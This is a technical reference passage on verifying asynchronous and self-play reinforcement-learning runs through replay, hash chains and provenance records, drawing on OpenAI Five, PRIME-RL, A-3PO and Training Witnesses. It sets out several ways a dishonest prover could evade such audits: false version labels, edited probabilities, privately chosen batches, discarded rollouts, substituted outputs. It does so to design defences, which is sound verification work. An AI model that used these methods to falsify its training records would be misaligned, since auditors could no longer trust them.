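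Each past version i had a score q_i, and the system chose it with probability

p_i = e^{q_i} / Σ_j e^{q_j}.

Every 320 updates, the current version joined the pool with a score equal to the highest there. When the learner beat version i, the score changed to

q_i − 0.01 / (N · p_i),

where N is the number of past versions. A loss left the score unchanged. Dividing by p_i compensates for popular opponents playing more games. A version with an average chance of selection loses 0.01 per defeat, and one with twice that chance loses 0.005. Because each result changes the probabilities used in the next calculation, the transcript needs the order in which results arrived.

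By April 2019 the run had made about seven million updates, enough to add about 22,000 versions to the pool. Each version has 159 million weights, so storing them all would take about 14 terabytes.

Berner and colleagues measured staleness in published versions, and the learner published a new version every 32 updates. Early in the project, actors played entire games of up to two hours before sending any data. By then the data could be thousands of updates old, and the resulting gradients were "often useless or destructive". In the final system, actors sent a fragment about once a minute, which kept staleness between zero and one version.

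To measure the effect of staleness, they held data in a queue before training on it, in runs much smaller than the main one. A delay of about eight versions (256 updates) slowed learning considerably, though it was only a few minutes long. A synchronous run, which removes staleness entirely, needed about as many updates as an asynchronous one to reach a given skill level but took almost three times as long.

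In another OpenAI Five experiment, fewer machines played games, so the learner reused each piece of data more often. Using data two or three times on average could halve the speed of learning, and a run that used it about six times never got beyond a low skill level. Having fewer machines also reduced the variety of games, which may partly explain these results. AlphaStar's learners used all their data twice, and Ape-X coped with much older data than OpenAI Five did, so no single limit on reuse or staleness would suit every honest run.

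### Changing the model during the run

OpenAI Five trained over ten months, while its developers kept adding features and the game changed. More than twenty times, they converted the existing model to a new design rather than starting again. They called this process surgery. In August 2018, one surgery doubled the size of the network's recurrent memory and increased its number of weights from about 44 million to 157 million.

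Segment replay measures the distance between two lists of weights, which is undefined if the lists have different lengths. The transcript therefore needs a separate kind of step for surgery. One simple form of surgery adds units to a layer with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so the network initially behaves exactly as before. A verifier who has the conversion program and the random numbers it used can repeat the operation without any training.

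Doubling the recurrent memory was harder. If the new memory units had started with zero weights, they would all have received the same updates and stayed identical, so the developers used small random weights and accepted a slight change in behaviour. After surgery they also set the learning rate to zero for several hours while the optimiser's running averages adjusted to the new design. Only those averages changed during that time, which is another reason to include them in checkpoints.

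The developers also had to convert the stored past opponents, because the actors ran only the newest code. Each surgery therefore changed the opponents' hashes, even though their play was supposed to stay the same. Unless the transcript links the old hash to the new one, a verifier can't tell a routine conversion from a substituted opponent.

Some operations failed, and the developers returned to earlier versions. Their estimate of the computation used a history that left out some changes and restarts. That was reasonable for an estimate with a stated margin of error, but a verifier enforcing a limit on computation would also need records of the abandoned branches.

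Berner and colleagues later trained a new model, called Rerun, from scratch in the final setup. Training took two months and about a fifth of the original run's computation, and Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against the original model. Its checkpoints form a much simpler chain than the original's, but the developers could set up Rerun only because of what they had learned from the first run.

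### Two learners and one frozen opponent

Suppose there are two learners, X and Y, and a frozen player, F. X is at version 10 and Y is at version 20. Each update uses one game to keep the example small.

| Game | Players | Winner | Update that uses the game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | X10 and F | F | X10 → X11 |
| 2 | X10 and Y20 | X10 | X11 → X12 |
| 3 | X11 and Y20 | X11 | Y20 → Y21 |
| 4 | X12 and F | F | X12 → X13 |

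Although Y has never played F, a different F could have led to a different Y21. F's moves shaped game 1, which produced X11, and X11 then played in game 3, which produced Y21. The history is a graph that links each version to the weights it came from and to the players in the game it trained on. The links can't form a loop, because a version has to exist before it can play.

The choice of opponent for game 4 depends on the earlier results. Before game 1, X had beaten F in 4 of 9 games and Y in 6 of 8, counting all versions together. After game 3, its win rates are 40 per cent against F and 80 per cent against Y. The weighting (1 − x)², where x is X's win rate, gives F 0.36 and Y 0.04, so F's share is 90 per cent. The coordinator draws 0.85, which is within F's range of 0 to 0.9, so F is selected.

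If Y20 had won game 2, X's win rate against Y would be 70 per cent, Y's weight would be 0.09 and F's range would end at 0.8, so the same random number would select Y.

A verifier needs more of the graph for some checks than for others. Replaying the step from Y20 to Y21 requires only Y20 and the record of game 3. Checking which policies made the moves in that game also requires X11. Checking why X12 played F requires the results of all the earlier games. A prover who submitted only X's checkpoints could show a valid series of updates, but the verifier couldn't tell where the opponent Y20 came from.

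### Language models in self-play

Developers now train language models in similar ways. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had one model play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. This training raised a four-billion-parameter model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. The two sides share weights, so one version number can identify both players. The record must still show which side made each move, because the learner trains on both sides with opposite rewards.

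The method also keeps a running average b of the results for each game and side:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, with advantage A = R − b.

R is the latest result and α sets how slowly the average changes. If b is 0.20 and α is 0.95, a win (R = 1) raises b to 0.24 and gives an advantage of 0.76. Earlier games affect the current update through b as well as through the weights, so a checkpoint has to include these averages.

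Other systems have a challenger set tasks for a solver. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses one model for both roles, with different prompts. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a general form in which each role has its own weights. In either case, the policy generates the questions as well as the answers, so a prover can't commit to a list of prompts in advance.

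In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to insert bugs into real software and then repair them. If a fraction s of the repair attempts succeed, the reward for inserting a valid bug is 1 − 1.8s, provided s is strictly between 0 and 1. A bug repaired in a quarter of attempts earns 0.55. To check that reward, a verifier needs the repair attempts and the policy version that made them. Failed repairs can also become new tasks, so one version may have inserted the original bug, another may have written the failed repair, and a third may be trying to fix the result.

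*SCOPE* is close to the worked example, with two learners and one frozen model. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) start a challenger, a solver and a judge from the same weights and never update the judge. In each of three rounds, the challenger trains for 20 steps on tasks that the previous solver attempts and the judge grades. The solver then trains for 20 steps on tasks from the new challenger. The challenger's difficulty reward is highest when the solver's average grade g is 0.5:

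max(0, 1 − |g − 0.5| / 0.5).

A grade of 0.4 gives a difficulty reward of 0.8. Before the solver trains, the system also discards tasks on which the previous solver's average grade was below 0.2 or above 0.8. Checking this filter requires the previous solver's answers and the judge's grades, even for tasks never used in an update.

Taking turns keeps the graph fairly simple because each learner's partner stays fixed during a stage. *J-Zero* (2026) likewise holds its challenger and judge fixed while the solver trains. Freezing the challenger permanently would be even simpler, but the solver stopped improving after the first round when Kwan and colleagues tried this.

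*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) compared four ways of choosing opponents from a pool of language models. On a maths task, all four scored higher (0.861 to 0.878) than training a single model (0.857). The differences between the four methods are hard to interpret because some runs were longer than others.

### Is an opponent part of the environment?

A transcript could record an opponent as part of the environment, like the rules of the game, or as a trained model that needs its own transcript.

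The mathematics of an update is a reason to treat the opponent as part of the environment. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this explicitly when training a language model on automatically generated games. *GameSmith* holds the other side's moves fixed while one side learns, and no gradient passes through the opponent. A verifier can therefore replay the update from the recorded game without loading the opponent. To check the opponent's moves, the verifier needs the opponent's weights, but not the history of their training. Requiring that history could also lead to a long series of audits, since the opponent may itself have trained against other opponents.

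But a developer can use an opponent to teach the learner in ways that fixed rules can't. If the developer built the opponent to lose whenever the learner made a particular move, training would reinforce that move, and every game and update in the transcript would be genuine. Training the opponent also uses computation. AlphaStar's twelve learners had equal hardware, so a transcript that covered one main agent and treated the others as environment would leave out eleven-twelfths of the learners' computation. That omission would matter a great deal under a limit on total computation or on reinforcement learning.

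Within a league, the stricter approach adds little work, because almost every opponent is an earlier version of one of the learners and its history is already in the graph. Opponents from outside the league take more work. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a quarter of its opponents from 20 fixed policies. Four of these came from training only for fast laps, and the other sixteen came from four agents that had trained together. Tracing them would require records of those separate runs.

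A sensible rule would require a transcript for any opponent the developer trained, and accept a committed copy of the program for a simple scripted one. This rule wouldn't cover outside models, such as Google's Gemini, which Liu and colleagues also used as a fixed training opponent for comparison with self-play. A transcript of that run could contain Gemini's moves, but neither the developer nor a verifier could load the model to check them, because Google doesn't publish its weights.

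## Does replaying an update show which policy generated its data?

When a verifier replays an update, the logged rollouts are inputs. Whether a false version label on a rollout changes the result depends on exactly what the prover falsified and on the loss, the formula that turns rollouts into a gradient.

### False labels and false probabilities

Suppose version 7 of a policy generated a token with probability 0.20. Version 8 would have given the same token a probability of 0.21, and the prover attributes the token to version 8 in the transcript.

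If the prover changed only the label, the log still contains 0.20, and most losses don't use the label. Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, a documentation page for the training software PRIME-RL, lists all the inputs to a custom loss. They include the advantages and the log-probabilities from both the current policy and the policy at the time of the rollout, but no version number. Replaying an update with such a loss gives the same result whatever the label.

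The prover may instead have given the learner the false probability, 0.21, during the real run. A replay with 0.21 then reproduces the update.

The replay can fail only if the log differs from what the learner used, as it would if the prover trained with 0.20 and later edited the log to 0.21 to match the label. Whether the edit changes the result depends on the loss.

### Losses that use the logged probability

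In a typical policy-gradient method, each token adds

w · A · ∇ log π_θ

to the gradient. A is the advantage, and w is a weight that depends on the importance ratio r = π_θ/μ, where μ is the logged behaviour probability. IMPALA truncates the ratio, so w is the smaller of r and a limit, which was 1 in its best runs. PPO sets w to zero if the ratio is already past the clipping limit in the direction that the advantage favours, and to r otherwise. The table gives w for the example token, with a PPO clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

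| Learner's probability | Logged probability | Ratio | Truncated at 1 | Truncated at 2 | PPO, positive advantage | PPO, negative advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.19 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

If the learner assigns the token a probability of 0.25, both ratios exceed 1. Truncating them at 1 makes the two updates identical, so replaying the update can't reveal the edit. If the learner assigns it 0.15, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.71, and the updates differ. With PPO, the same small edit can determine whether the token contributes to the gradient, as in the earlier clipping example.

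With a higher limit, fewer edits leave the update unchanged. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) gives 1.5 to 5 as the typical range for limits on single tokens. A long answer will usually contain some tokens with ratios below the limit, so editing the whole answer would change the update.

But some methods multiply the ratios of all the tokens in an answer and truncate the product at a limit, typically between 2 and 10. As Li points out, an average ratio of 1.1 gives a product of about 2.6 over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100. If the false version's ratios averaged 1.05, the product over 100 tokens would be about 130. A limit of 10 reduces both 100-token products to 10, so the prover could edit all 100 probabilities without changing the update.

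Even a real difference may be too small to notice. If one answer in a batch of 128 has ratios that are all 5 per cent too low, and the answers contribute equally, the average gradient changes by about 0.04 per cent. A change that small could easily fall within the tolerance a replay must allow for rounding errors.

Some losses use the behaviour probabilities more than once. In COPC, Hu and colleagues also use the ratios of later tokens to calculate the advantages of earlier ones. Editing the behaviour probability of token 900 can therefore change the advantages of the 899 tokens before it.

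### Decoupled PPO

AReaL's objective, with its separate proximal policy, is a form of decoupled PPO. The idea comes from Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*. They noticed that the "old" policy in ordinary PPO has two purposes. It is the denominator of the importance ratio, and there it has to be the behaviour policy, or the gradient is biased. It is also the reference point for limiting the size of an update, and any recent policy can serve for that. Rewriting PPO's objective separates the two:

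(1/π_old) · min(π_θ · A, clip(π_θ, (1 − ε)π_old, (1 + ε)π_old) · A).

The π_old in front must be the behaviour policy, but the two π_old terms inside the clip can be the proximal policy. Without clipping, the proximal policy drops out, leaving only the ordinary importance ratio.

Suppose the proximal policy gives the example token 0.24 and the current policy gives it 0.25. The clip applies to their ratio, 0.25/0.24 = 1.04, which is within the range. The token's weight is 1.25 with the true behaviour probability and 1.19 with the false one. If the current policy instead gives the token 0.30, the ratio is 1.25, which is above the range, and with a positive advantage the token contributes nothing to the update with either behaviour probability. Editing the behaviour probability can therefore change a token's weight, but it doesn't affect whether the token is clipped.

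The verl software can run either way. Its decoupled mode calculates the proximal probabilities, and its bypass mode saves time by using the logged probabilities for both purposes. For the token at 0.25 with a positive advantage, the weight is 1.25 in decoupled mode and zero in bypass mode. If the transcript left out the mode, a verifier could reject an honest update.

Hilton and colleagues tested decoupled PPO on 16 video games by holding data back for a fixed number of rounds, each 65,536 steps of play, before training on it. Performance dropped little until the data was about eight rounds old. When the behaviour policy was used both to correct for off-policy data and to limit how far each update moved the policy, even a short delay hurt learning, though this version was more stable with very old data.

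Using a policy from a fixed number of updates ago would mean storing every version in between, so they used a moving average of the weights as the proximal policy:

θ_prox ← β · θ_prox + (1 − β) · θ.

With β = 0.9, the average is about nine updates old. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to language models. A checkpoint for a run that uses it has to include the averaged weights.

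### A-3PO uses the version number

Calculating the proximal probabilities takes an extra pass through the model at every training step. Li, Wu and Shen (2026), in *A-3PO*, avoid this by estimating them from two probabilities that the learner already has:

log π_prox = α · log π_behav + (1 − α) · log π_θ.

α is 1 for fresh data and 1/d for data that is d training steps old. The ratio that PPO clips then becomes (π_θ/π_behav)^(1/d). This is below 1 + ε whenever the ordinary importance ratio is below (1 + ε)^d. With ε = 0.2, the upper limit on the ordinary ratio is 1.2 for data one step old, 1.44 for two steps, 1.73 for three and 4.3 for eight. Guan and colleagues prove more generally that interpolating in this way only moves the clipping limits, without recovering the policy that the estimate stands in for.

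Here a false version label can change the update even if all the logged probabilities are correct. Suppose the learner is at version 10, counting one version per training step, and assigns a token a probability of 0.30. The logged probability is 0.20, so the ratio is 1.5. If version 7 generated the token, the data is three steps old and the limit is 1.73, so the token contributes to the update. Changing the label to version 8 lowers the limit to 1.44, which the ratio exceeds, so the token contributes nothing if its advantage is positive.

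A replay would detect a label that the prover changed after training if the change moved some tokens across the limit. It wouldn't detect a false label that the learner used during the run. A prover could benefit from such a label, since overstating the age of the data loosens the limit on each update.

A-3PO trained an eight-billion-parameter model in 14.5 hours, with a final score of 0.623. Training with exact proximal probabilities took 16.1 hours and scored 0.627, while synchronous training took 26.2 hours and scored 0.443. The headline speed-up of 1.8 times is relative to synchronous training, and the speed-up over the exact calculation is only 1.1 times. AReaL's *Proximal Log-Probability Approximation* lists both A-3PO and the exact calculation as settings, so the transcript has to record which one the developer chose.

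### INTELLECT-2 leaves out the behaviour policy

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run whose loss doesn't use the behaviour policy. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers generated on outside contributors' computers. The log-probabilities from the generation software were numerically unstable, so the learner recalculated them with the policy from the start of each training step.

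Each step used 4,096 answers and made eight updates from them. In the first update, the current policy is the policy from the start of the step, so every ratio is 1, apart from rounding. In the other seven, the ratio measures only how far the learner has moved since the step began. The answers came from weights at least two steps (16 updates) old, and the loss doesn't correct for that lag.

If the policy at the start of the step gives the example token a probability of 0.24 and the current policy gives it 0.25, the ratio is 1.04, even if another company's model wrote the answer. The replay doesn't use the label or the behaviour probability, so a false value for either wouldn't change the result. Prime Intellect checked the origin of the answers separately, using fingerprints of the model's activations.

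Hilton and colleagues had tested the same choice on video games and found that training became highly unstable with even slightly old data. But in Jaghouar and colleagues' tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewards matched those of synchronous training at lags of up to four steps. Perhaps their policy changed much less per step, so the missing corrections would have been small.

### PRIME-RL's later losses

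Prime Intellect built PRIME-RL for the INTELLECT-2 run, and later versions do correct for stale data. Prime Intellect's *Async* gives each token the weight min(π/μ, δ), where π is the current policy's probability, μ is the probability under the policy that generated the rollout, and δ is a limit. The current default, which Prime Intellect calls INTELLECT Policy Optimization (IPO), has no limit on the ratio but drops tokens whose probability has changed too much:

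w = π/μ if |π − μ| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

The default value of ε is 0.3. If the learner gives the example token a probability of 0.25, the token's weight is 1.25 with the true behaviour probability and 1.19 with the false one. If the learner gives it a probability of 0.505, the change is 0.305 from the true behaviour probability and 0.295 from the false one. Only the first change exceeds ε, so the token is dropped when the true probability is used but kept with a weight of 2.4 when the false one is used.

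The weights of rare tokens are especially sensitive to the logged probability. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the change is tiny but the weight is 10, and editing the logged probability to 0.002 cuts the weight to 5. With this loss, a replay is therefore a much better test of whether the log matches the run than it was for INTELLECT-2.

Whether a token is dropped also depends on the settings. An earlier version of IPO had a default ε of 0.1, which would drop a token whose probability rose from 0.20 to 0.40, while the current default would keep it.

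PRIME-RL also uses version labels to decide which tokens to train on. By default, it leaves out tokens more than eight versions old, so relabeling a token from eight versions old to nine removes it from the update. Some generation software doesn't label individual tokens, and PRIME-RL then labels every token with the version from when the rollout was dispatched. If new weights arrive partway through the answer, the later labels will be wrong even in an honest run. The logged probabilities will still be right, so the update won't change unless the error moves a token across the limit.

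### Checking the probabilities against the weights

Replay checks the arithmetic of an update, given its logged inputs. Depending on the loss, it may also reveal that the prover edited those inputs after training. It doesn't show that the named policy version produced the logged probabilities. To check that, the verifier has to recalculate the probabilities with that version's weights. In the example, version 7 gives 0.20, which matches the original log, while version 8 gives 0.21.

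Some learners make this comparison during training. Guan and colleagues describe losses that recalculate a token's probability with the version that generated it, divide the result by the logged probability, and drop the token if the ratio is too far from 1. Replaying such an update requires loading the version named in the label, so a false label can change which tokens are dropped. With the false label, the ratio would be 0.21/0.20 = 1.05, and a strict limit of 1.03 would drop the token.

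In asynchronous systems, however, the learner has often discarded the old version and uses a later one. The overall importance ratio is still correct because the substitute cancels out, but the comparison no longer tests the label. Keeping the old version requires extra memory and repeated loading. A developer could instead run a separate model to calculate the old probabilities, or interrupt the actors before each update and calculate them while the old weights are still loaded.

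The verifier also has to allow for small differences between the generation and training software. PRIME-RL logs the mismatch between their probabilities separately for each range of staleness. For tokens with a staleness of zero, the mismatch is purely numerical, so it gives the verifier an estimate of the noise in an honest run. If the noise is around 0.002 for a token like the one in the example, the verifier can distinguish 0.20 from 0.21 from that token alone, but if it is 0.02, the verifier has to compare many tokens.

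A match doesn't prove that the named version generated the text, because a prover can run version 8 over another model's answer and log version 8's probabilities for it.

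## What record would tie each update to the policies behind it?

Replaying an update shows that the logged rollouts lead from one set of weights to the next. To show where the rollouts came from, a transcript also needs a provenance record, a committed log that links each update to its rollouts and each rollout to its behaviour policies. No published scheme appears to contain all of this. The design below is this reference's own combination of published parts, and nobody has tested it.

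### Versions, rollouts and updates

The record has three kinds of entry.

| Entry | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Version | A hash of the learner's weights and optimiser state, and a hash of the copy that actors load |
| Rollout | The task, random seed and sampling settings; the versions of the environment and the generation software; each span of tokens with the hash of the policy version that generated it; the logged probabilities; the reward |
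| Update | The hash of the prior state, the hashes of the rollouts in the order of use, the training settings, and the hash of the next state |

Hashes identify versions more reliably than version numbers. OpenAI Five's developers sometimes went back to an earlier version and continued training from there, so a run like that can contain two different sets of weights numbered 500. The hash has to cover the weights and everything else the next update depends on, such as a value network, a target network or a moving average of the weights.

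Each version needs two hashes because the learner usually keeps its weights as 32-bit numbers and sends the actors a 16-bit copy. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that about 99 per cent of the 16-bit weights stay the same from one update to the next. Most single updates change a weight by less than roughly 1/256 of its value, which is too small for the 16-bit format to represent. These changes still add up in the 32-bit weights until they eventually alter the 16-bit copy. A verifier therefore needs the 32-bit weights to replay an update and the 16-bit weights to check a rollout. Actors can hash the copy they have loaded and compare the result with the hash in the version entry.

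For a game between several policies, the rollout entry records which policy version chose each side's moves, and those links form the league graph described earlier. If the learner draws from a replay buffer, the update entry also has to refer to the buffer's log.

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, built a small ledger of this general kind. Liu trained eight small networks on each of two simple control tasks, one of them balancing a pole on a moving cart. The ledger records every environment step and every update in one hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. Each update entry also contains hashes of the weights before and after the update. To check a recorded episode, a verifier resets the environment with the recorded seed, repeats the recorded actions and requires exactly the same states and rewards. The verifier doesn't need the policy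 weights, so checking rewards this way in a simulated environment takes little compute. But the check doesn't show what chose the actions, and Liu points out that the chain can't establish that whoever kept the record was honest.

An early version of this ledger hashed a counter and a label that had no effect on training, so two identical runs got different hashes. Liu fixed this by hashing only the step number, the gradient and the weights before and after the update. Arrival times and machine names cause the same problem in a provenance record because a verifier who replays an update can't reproduce them, so they belong in the log under a separate hash.

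### The update chain in Training Witnesses

The most developed form of the update entry comes from Liu and Sharma, whose method, Training Witnesses, dates from September 2026. A recording program runs alongside the training code and does the following for every update:

1. It commits to the weights, the optimiser state and the batch before the update.
2. It commits to the weights and the optimiser state after the update.
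3. It hashes both commitments together with the chain so far, and turns the result into a random number that decides whether to check this update. In the performance tests, the chance was 1 per cent.
4. If the number selects the update, the program restores the earlier state, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

The random number depends on the result of the update, so a dishonest trainer has to commit to that result before learning whether the program will check it. The hash also uses a secret key that changes after each use, which stops the trainer from trying variants of an update until one avoids being checked. Each update has to start from the state where the previous one ended, so the trainer can't swap the weights between entries.

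Cryptographically hashing billions of weights at every update would be slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a set of fixed random vectors and hashes the much smaller result, called a sketch. For example, if a row has three weights, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and there is a single vector (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), the product is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.1. Changing any one weight changes the product, but raising the second by 0.1 and lowering the third by 0.1 does not. In general, a forger who alters a row must change more weights in it than there are vectors to leave the sketch unchanged, so at least 51 weights if there are 50 vectors.

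A check compares the sketch, the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. Training on undeclared data would normally change the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, so comparing the optimiser state should expose it. If each false update has a 1 per cent chance of being checked, and every check of a false update catches it, the probability that all of them go undetected is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, for 100 false updates and 0.7 per cent for 500.

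On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. The checks happen immediately on the trainer's own machines, so the trainer needn't store a checkpoint for every update, but the verifier must trust the recording program. The security proofs assume a cryptographic system that can prove the program ran correctly. For speed, the working version instead relies on obfuscated code that the trainer supposedly can't alter. Liu and Sharma had a coding agent, Kimi K3, try to forge a certificate. It failed after eight hours, but they did not commission a full security audit.

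The method certifies that a declared function turned one state and one batch into the next state. The trainer supplies the batch, so the method does not check where the batch came from.

To certify where rollouts came from, the method would need to cover generation as well:

- The recording program would treat generation as a second declared function, whose inputs are the actor's weights, the prompt, the seed and any responses from tools, and whose outputs are the tokens and their probabilities.
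- It would commit to the actor's weights at the start of a rollout and at every reload, and match them to a version entry.
- It would select some finished rollouts at random and check them while the actor still had access to the weights.
- The update function would accept only rollouts that had an entry of this kind.

The method's public leaderboard can already record an evaluation's inputs and outputs in a similar way, as a declared function, though it doesn't verify the scoring. Checking rollouts immediately would also avoid much of the storage discussed below.

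The declared function has to be closed, meaning that everything it depends on is an input. Training software can already export an update step in this form. But generation software produces many answers at once, loads new weights partway through and waits for outside tools, so capturing it as a closed function would take considerably more work.

### OVIG fixes the schedule first

Su and colleagues designed OVIG for customers who pay a provider to train a model. Before training starts, the customer publishes the initial model, the dataset, the batch schedule and the random seeds, so anyone can work out which batch belongs to which update.

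The provider saves its state at regular intervals and, after training, commits to all the saved states with one Merkle root. After this commitment, a public random value, such as the hash of a later block in a blockchain, selects the intervals that a committee will replay. The final state of one interval is also the first state of the next, so the provider can't submit unconnected honest segments. The method assumes that most committee members are honest, and the provider loses a deposit if it fails the check.

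OVIG lets the provider wait until the end of training to commit to the states because the provider has little to choose. A dishonest provider could spend weeks composing a false history, but every batch would still have to match the published schedule. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the provider also supplies the rollouts. If it committed to everything at the end, it could adjust the rollouts and weights together until they matched, so it has to commit to both during the run.

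The published task can still include the prompts, the reward rule, the filtering rule and the method for deriving seeds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that batches came from a committed dataset according to a declared rule, optionally without revealing which items were selected. Counters in the same system enforce quotas on data sources. For reinforcement learning, a similar proof could show that the developer took prompts in the declared order, but it would not verify anything about the answers.

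### The order of the commitments

Hashes can show the order of events without a clock. If a rollout entry contains the hash of version 20, then version 20 existed before the entry, because nobody can predict the hash of weights that don't exist yet. In the same way, an update entry that contains a rollout's hash must have been written after the rollout.

| Order | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
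| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights before rollout | Building a behaviour policy afterwards to fit existing text | Taking text from another source and attributing it to a genuine version |
| Rollout before update | Changing the text, probabilities, labels or reward once the update is on record | Trying out updates in private and recording only the rollouts that gave the preferred result |
| Update before audit draw | Making only the audited updates honest | A few false updates that the draw happens to miss |

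Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers from another company's model. The developer could train a copy of its own policy on those answers until the copy gave them high probabilities, then name the copy as the behaviour policy. This doesn't work if every behaviour policy must already have a version entry on the learner's own chain of updates.

Recording the rollout before the update gives limited protection, because the prover can use the current weights to calculate the update from any batch before committing to that batch. It could try 1,000 batches, keep the one that moves the model in the direction it wants, and then record the rollout and update in the right order.

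A start entry removes much of this freedom. Before an actor generates anything, the prover commits to the task, the policy version and a running number for the rollout. The seed then follows from a formula such as

seed = H(version hash ∘ task ∘ start number ∘ r),

where H is the hash function, ∘ joins strings, and r is a random value that the verifier releases after the version entry. The prover can't look for a convenient seed, and can't calculate the seed before r is known. If the declared rule also says that the learner takes rollouts in order of completion, the prover can't choose the batch openly either, although it can still delay a rollout and blame the network.

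Even with a fixed seed, a prover could influence an answer by choosing when the actor updates its weights during generation. An actor that loads version 21 after token 300 may produce a different answer from one that loads it after token 301. The prover could try many switching points in private and record the one that gave the best answer.

A prover could also write the entire chain in the correct order after training. To prevent this, the prover has to send the newest hash to someone else at regular intervals during the run. At 32 bytes per update, the hashes for 6,000 updates take up only 192 kilobytes. Sending them on a schedule also increases the hardware needed for private experiments. If the verifier expects an update every 30 seconds, a prover who wants to try 1,000 batches for each update needs roughly 1,000 times the learner's hardware to keep up.

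Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a similar order for pre-training, in which an auditor signs the end of a stretch of the hash chain before anyone opens the audit seed. They argue that auditors also need an independent witness, because the prover writes all the commitments and could describe computation that never happened. Their witness is a device that hashes the traffic between machines. In an actor-learner system, that traffic would include new weights sent to the actors and finished rollouts sent back.

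### Rollouts that never reach the learner

A prover who can discard rollouts without a trace can steer training with genuine ones. Suppose the policy shows some unusual behaviour in 2 per cent of its answers. The prover generates 50 answers to each prompt and trains on one that shows the behaviour whenever there is one. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64,

so about 64 per cent of the training answers show a behaviour that the policy itself shows 2 per cent of the time. Every one of them has a true version label, a valid seed and correct probabilities.

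Leaving discarded rollouts out of the record also understates the computation used in a run. Generating rollouts can take up most of that computation, so a limit on reinforcement learning compute would be easy to exceed if only the rollouts used in training counted towards it. Removing one answer from a group also changes the advantages of the other answers.

DAPO, AReaL, PRIME-RL and many other systems discard rollouts for ordinary reasons. A rule against discarding would exclude most current systems, so the record has to account instead for every rollout that starts, including the discarded ones.

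Rollout start numbers run in sequence without gaps, and each must eventually lead to one of four outcomes: an update used the rollout, a named rule removed it, it failed, or it was unfinished when the run ended. The entry for a removed rollout must include the information the rule depends on, such as the rewards of the whole group or the size of the queue. The prover should also keep the text of removed rollouts, because a verifier can't recalculate a reward from a hash.

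Failures are harder to judge, because a machine may really have crashed or the prover may have reported a failure to discard an answer it didn't want. The start entry fixes the task, version and seed, so if generation is repeatable, the verifier can rerun a sample of the failed rollouts and check whether their answers differ systematically from those the learner used. Rollouts that depend on live websites or other changing tools can't be repeated this way, and an unusually high failure rate may be the only sign of selection among them.

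Numbering doesn't cover answers that a prover generates privately on unrecorded machines. These answers can't easily enter the record because their seeds won't match the formula, but the prover could still use them to decide which prompts to start. The prover should therefore commit to the order of the prompts before the run.

### Five versions and four rollouts

In this example, the learner trains on one rollout per update and takes rollouts in the order they finish. Answers may have up to 900 tokens, and a declared rule removes any that reach the limit. The first update uses Z, an earlier rollout already in the queue. Each update row also serves as the version entry for the weights that the update produces.

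| No. | Entry | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Version 20 | Hashes of the weights and optimiser state |
| 2 | Start of A | Task 1, start number 1, version 20 |
| 3 | Start of B | Task 2, start number 2, version 20 |
| 4 | End of A | Tokens 1–500 from version 20; reward 1 |
| 5 | Update | Version 20 → 21, using Z |
| 6 | Switch in B | Version 21 takes over after token 300 |
| 7 | Start of C | Task 3, start number 3, version 21 |
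| 8 | End of B | Tokens 1–300 from version 20, tokens 301–800 from version 21; reward 0 |
| 9 | End of C | Tokens 1–900 from version 21; removed at the length limit |
| 10 | Update | Version 21 → 22, using A |
| 11 | Start of D | Task 4, start number 4, version 22 |
| 12 | End of D | Tokens 1–600 from version 22; reward 1 |
| 13 | Update | Version 22 → 23, using B |
| 14 | Update | Version 23 → 24, using D |

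A and D each have a staleness of 1 when the learner uses them. B's first 300 tokens have a staleness of 2 and its other 500 have a staleness of 1.

To replay the update from version 22 to version 23, a verifier loads the full state of version 22 along with B's tokens, probabilities and reward. To check which policies generated B, the verifier instead needs the 16-bit weights of versions 20 and 21, and has to know whether the actor kept or recalculated its cache when it switched between them. The verifier also needs version 23 to replay the last update, even though that version generated none of these rollouts.

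The start numbers account for all four rollouts. The learner used A, B and D, and the length rule removed C. The verifier can also use version 21 to test whether C would have run to 900 tokens.

Suppose the prover tries to falsify the record. It might claim that version 21 generated all of B, to make the data look fresher. B's start entry comes before version 21 existed, so anyone can reject the claim without loading a model. The prover might change A's reward after seeing version 22, but then A's hash would no longer match the one in entry 10. If it deleted entry 9, start number 3 would have no outcome.

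The prover could also replace D with an answer from another model and log the probabilities that version 22 gives to that text. The entries would be in the right order, the numbers would be consistent, and replaying the last update would give version 24. To detect the substitution, the verifier would have to test whether D came from version 22.

### What it costs to keep the weights

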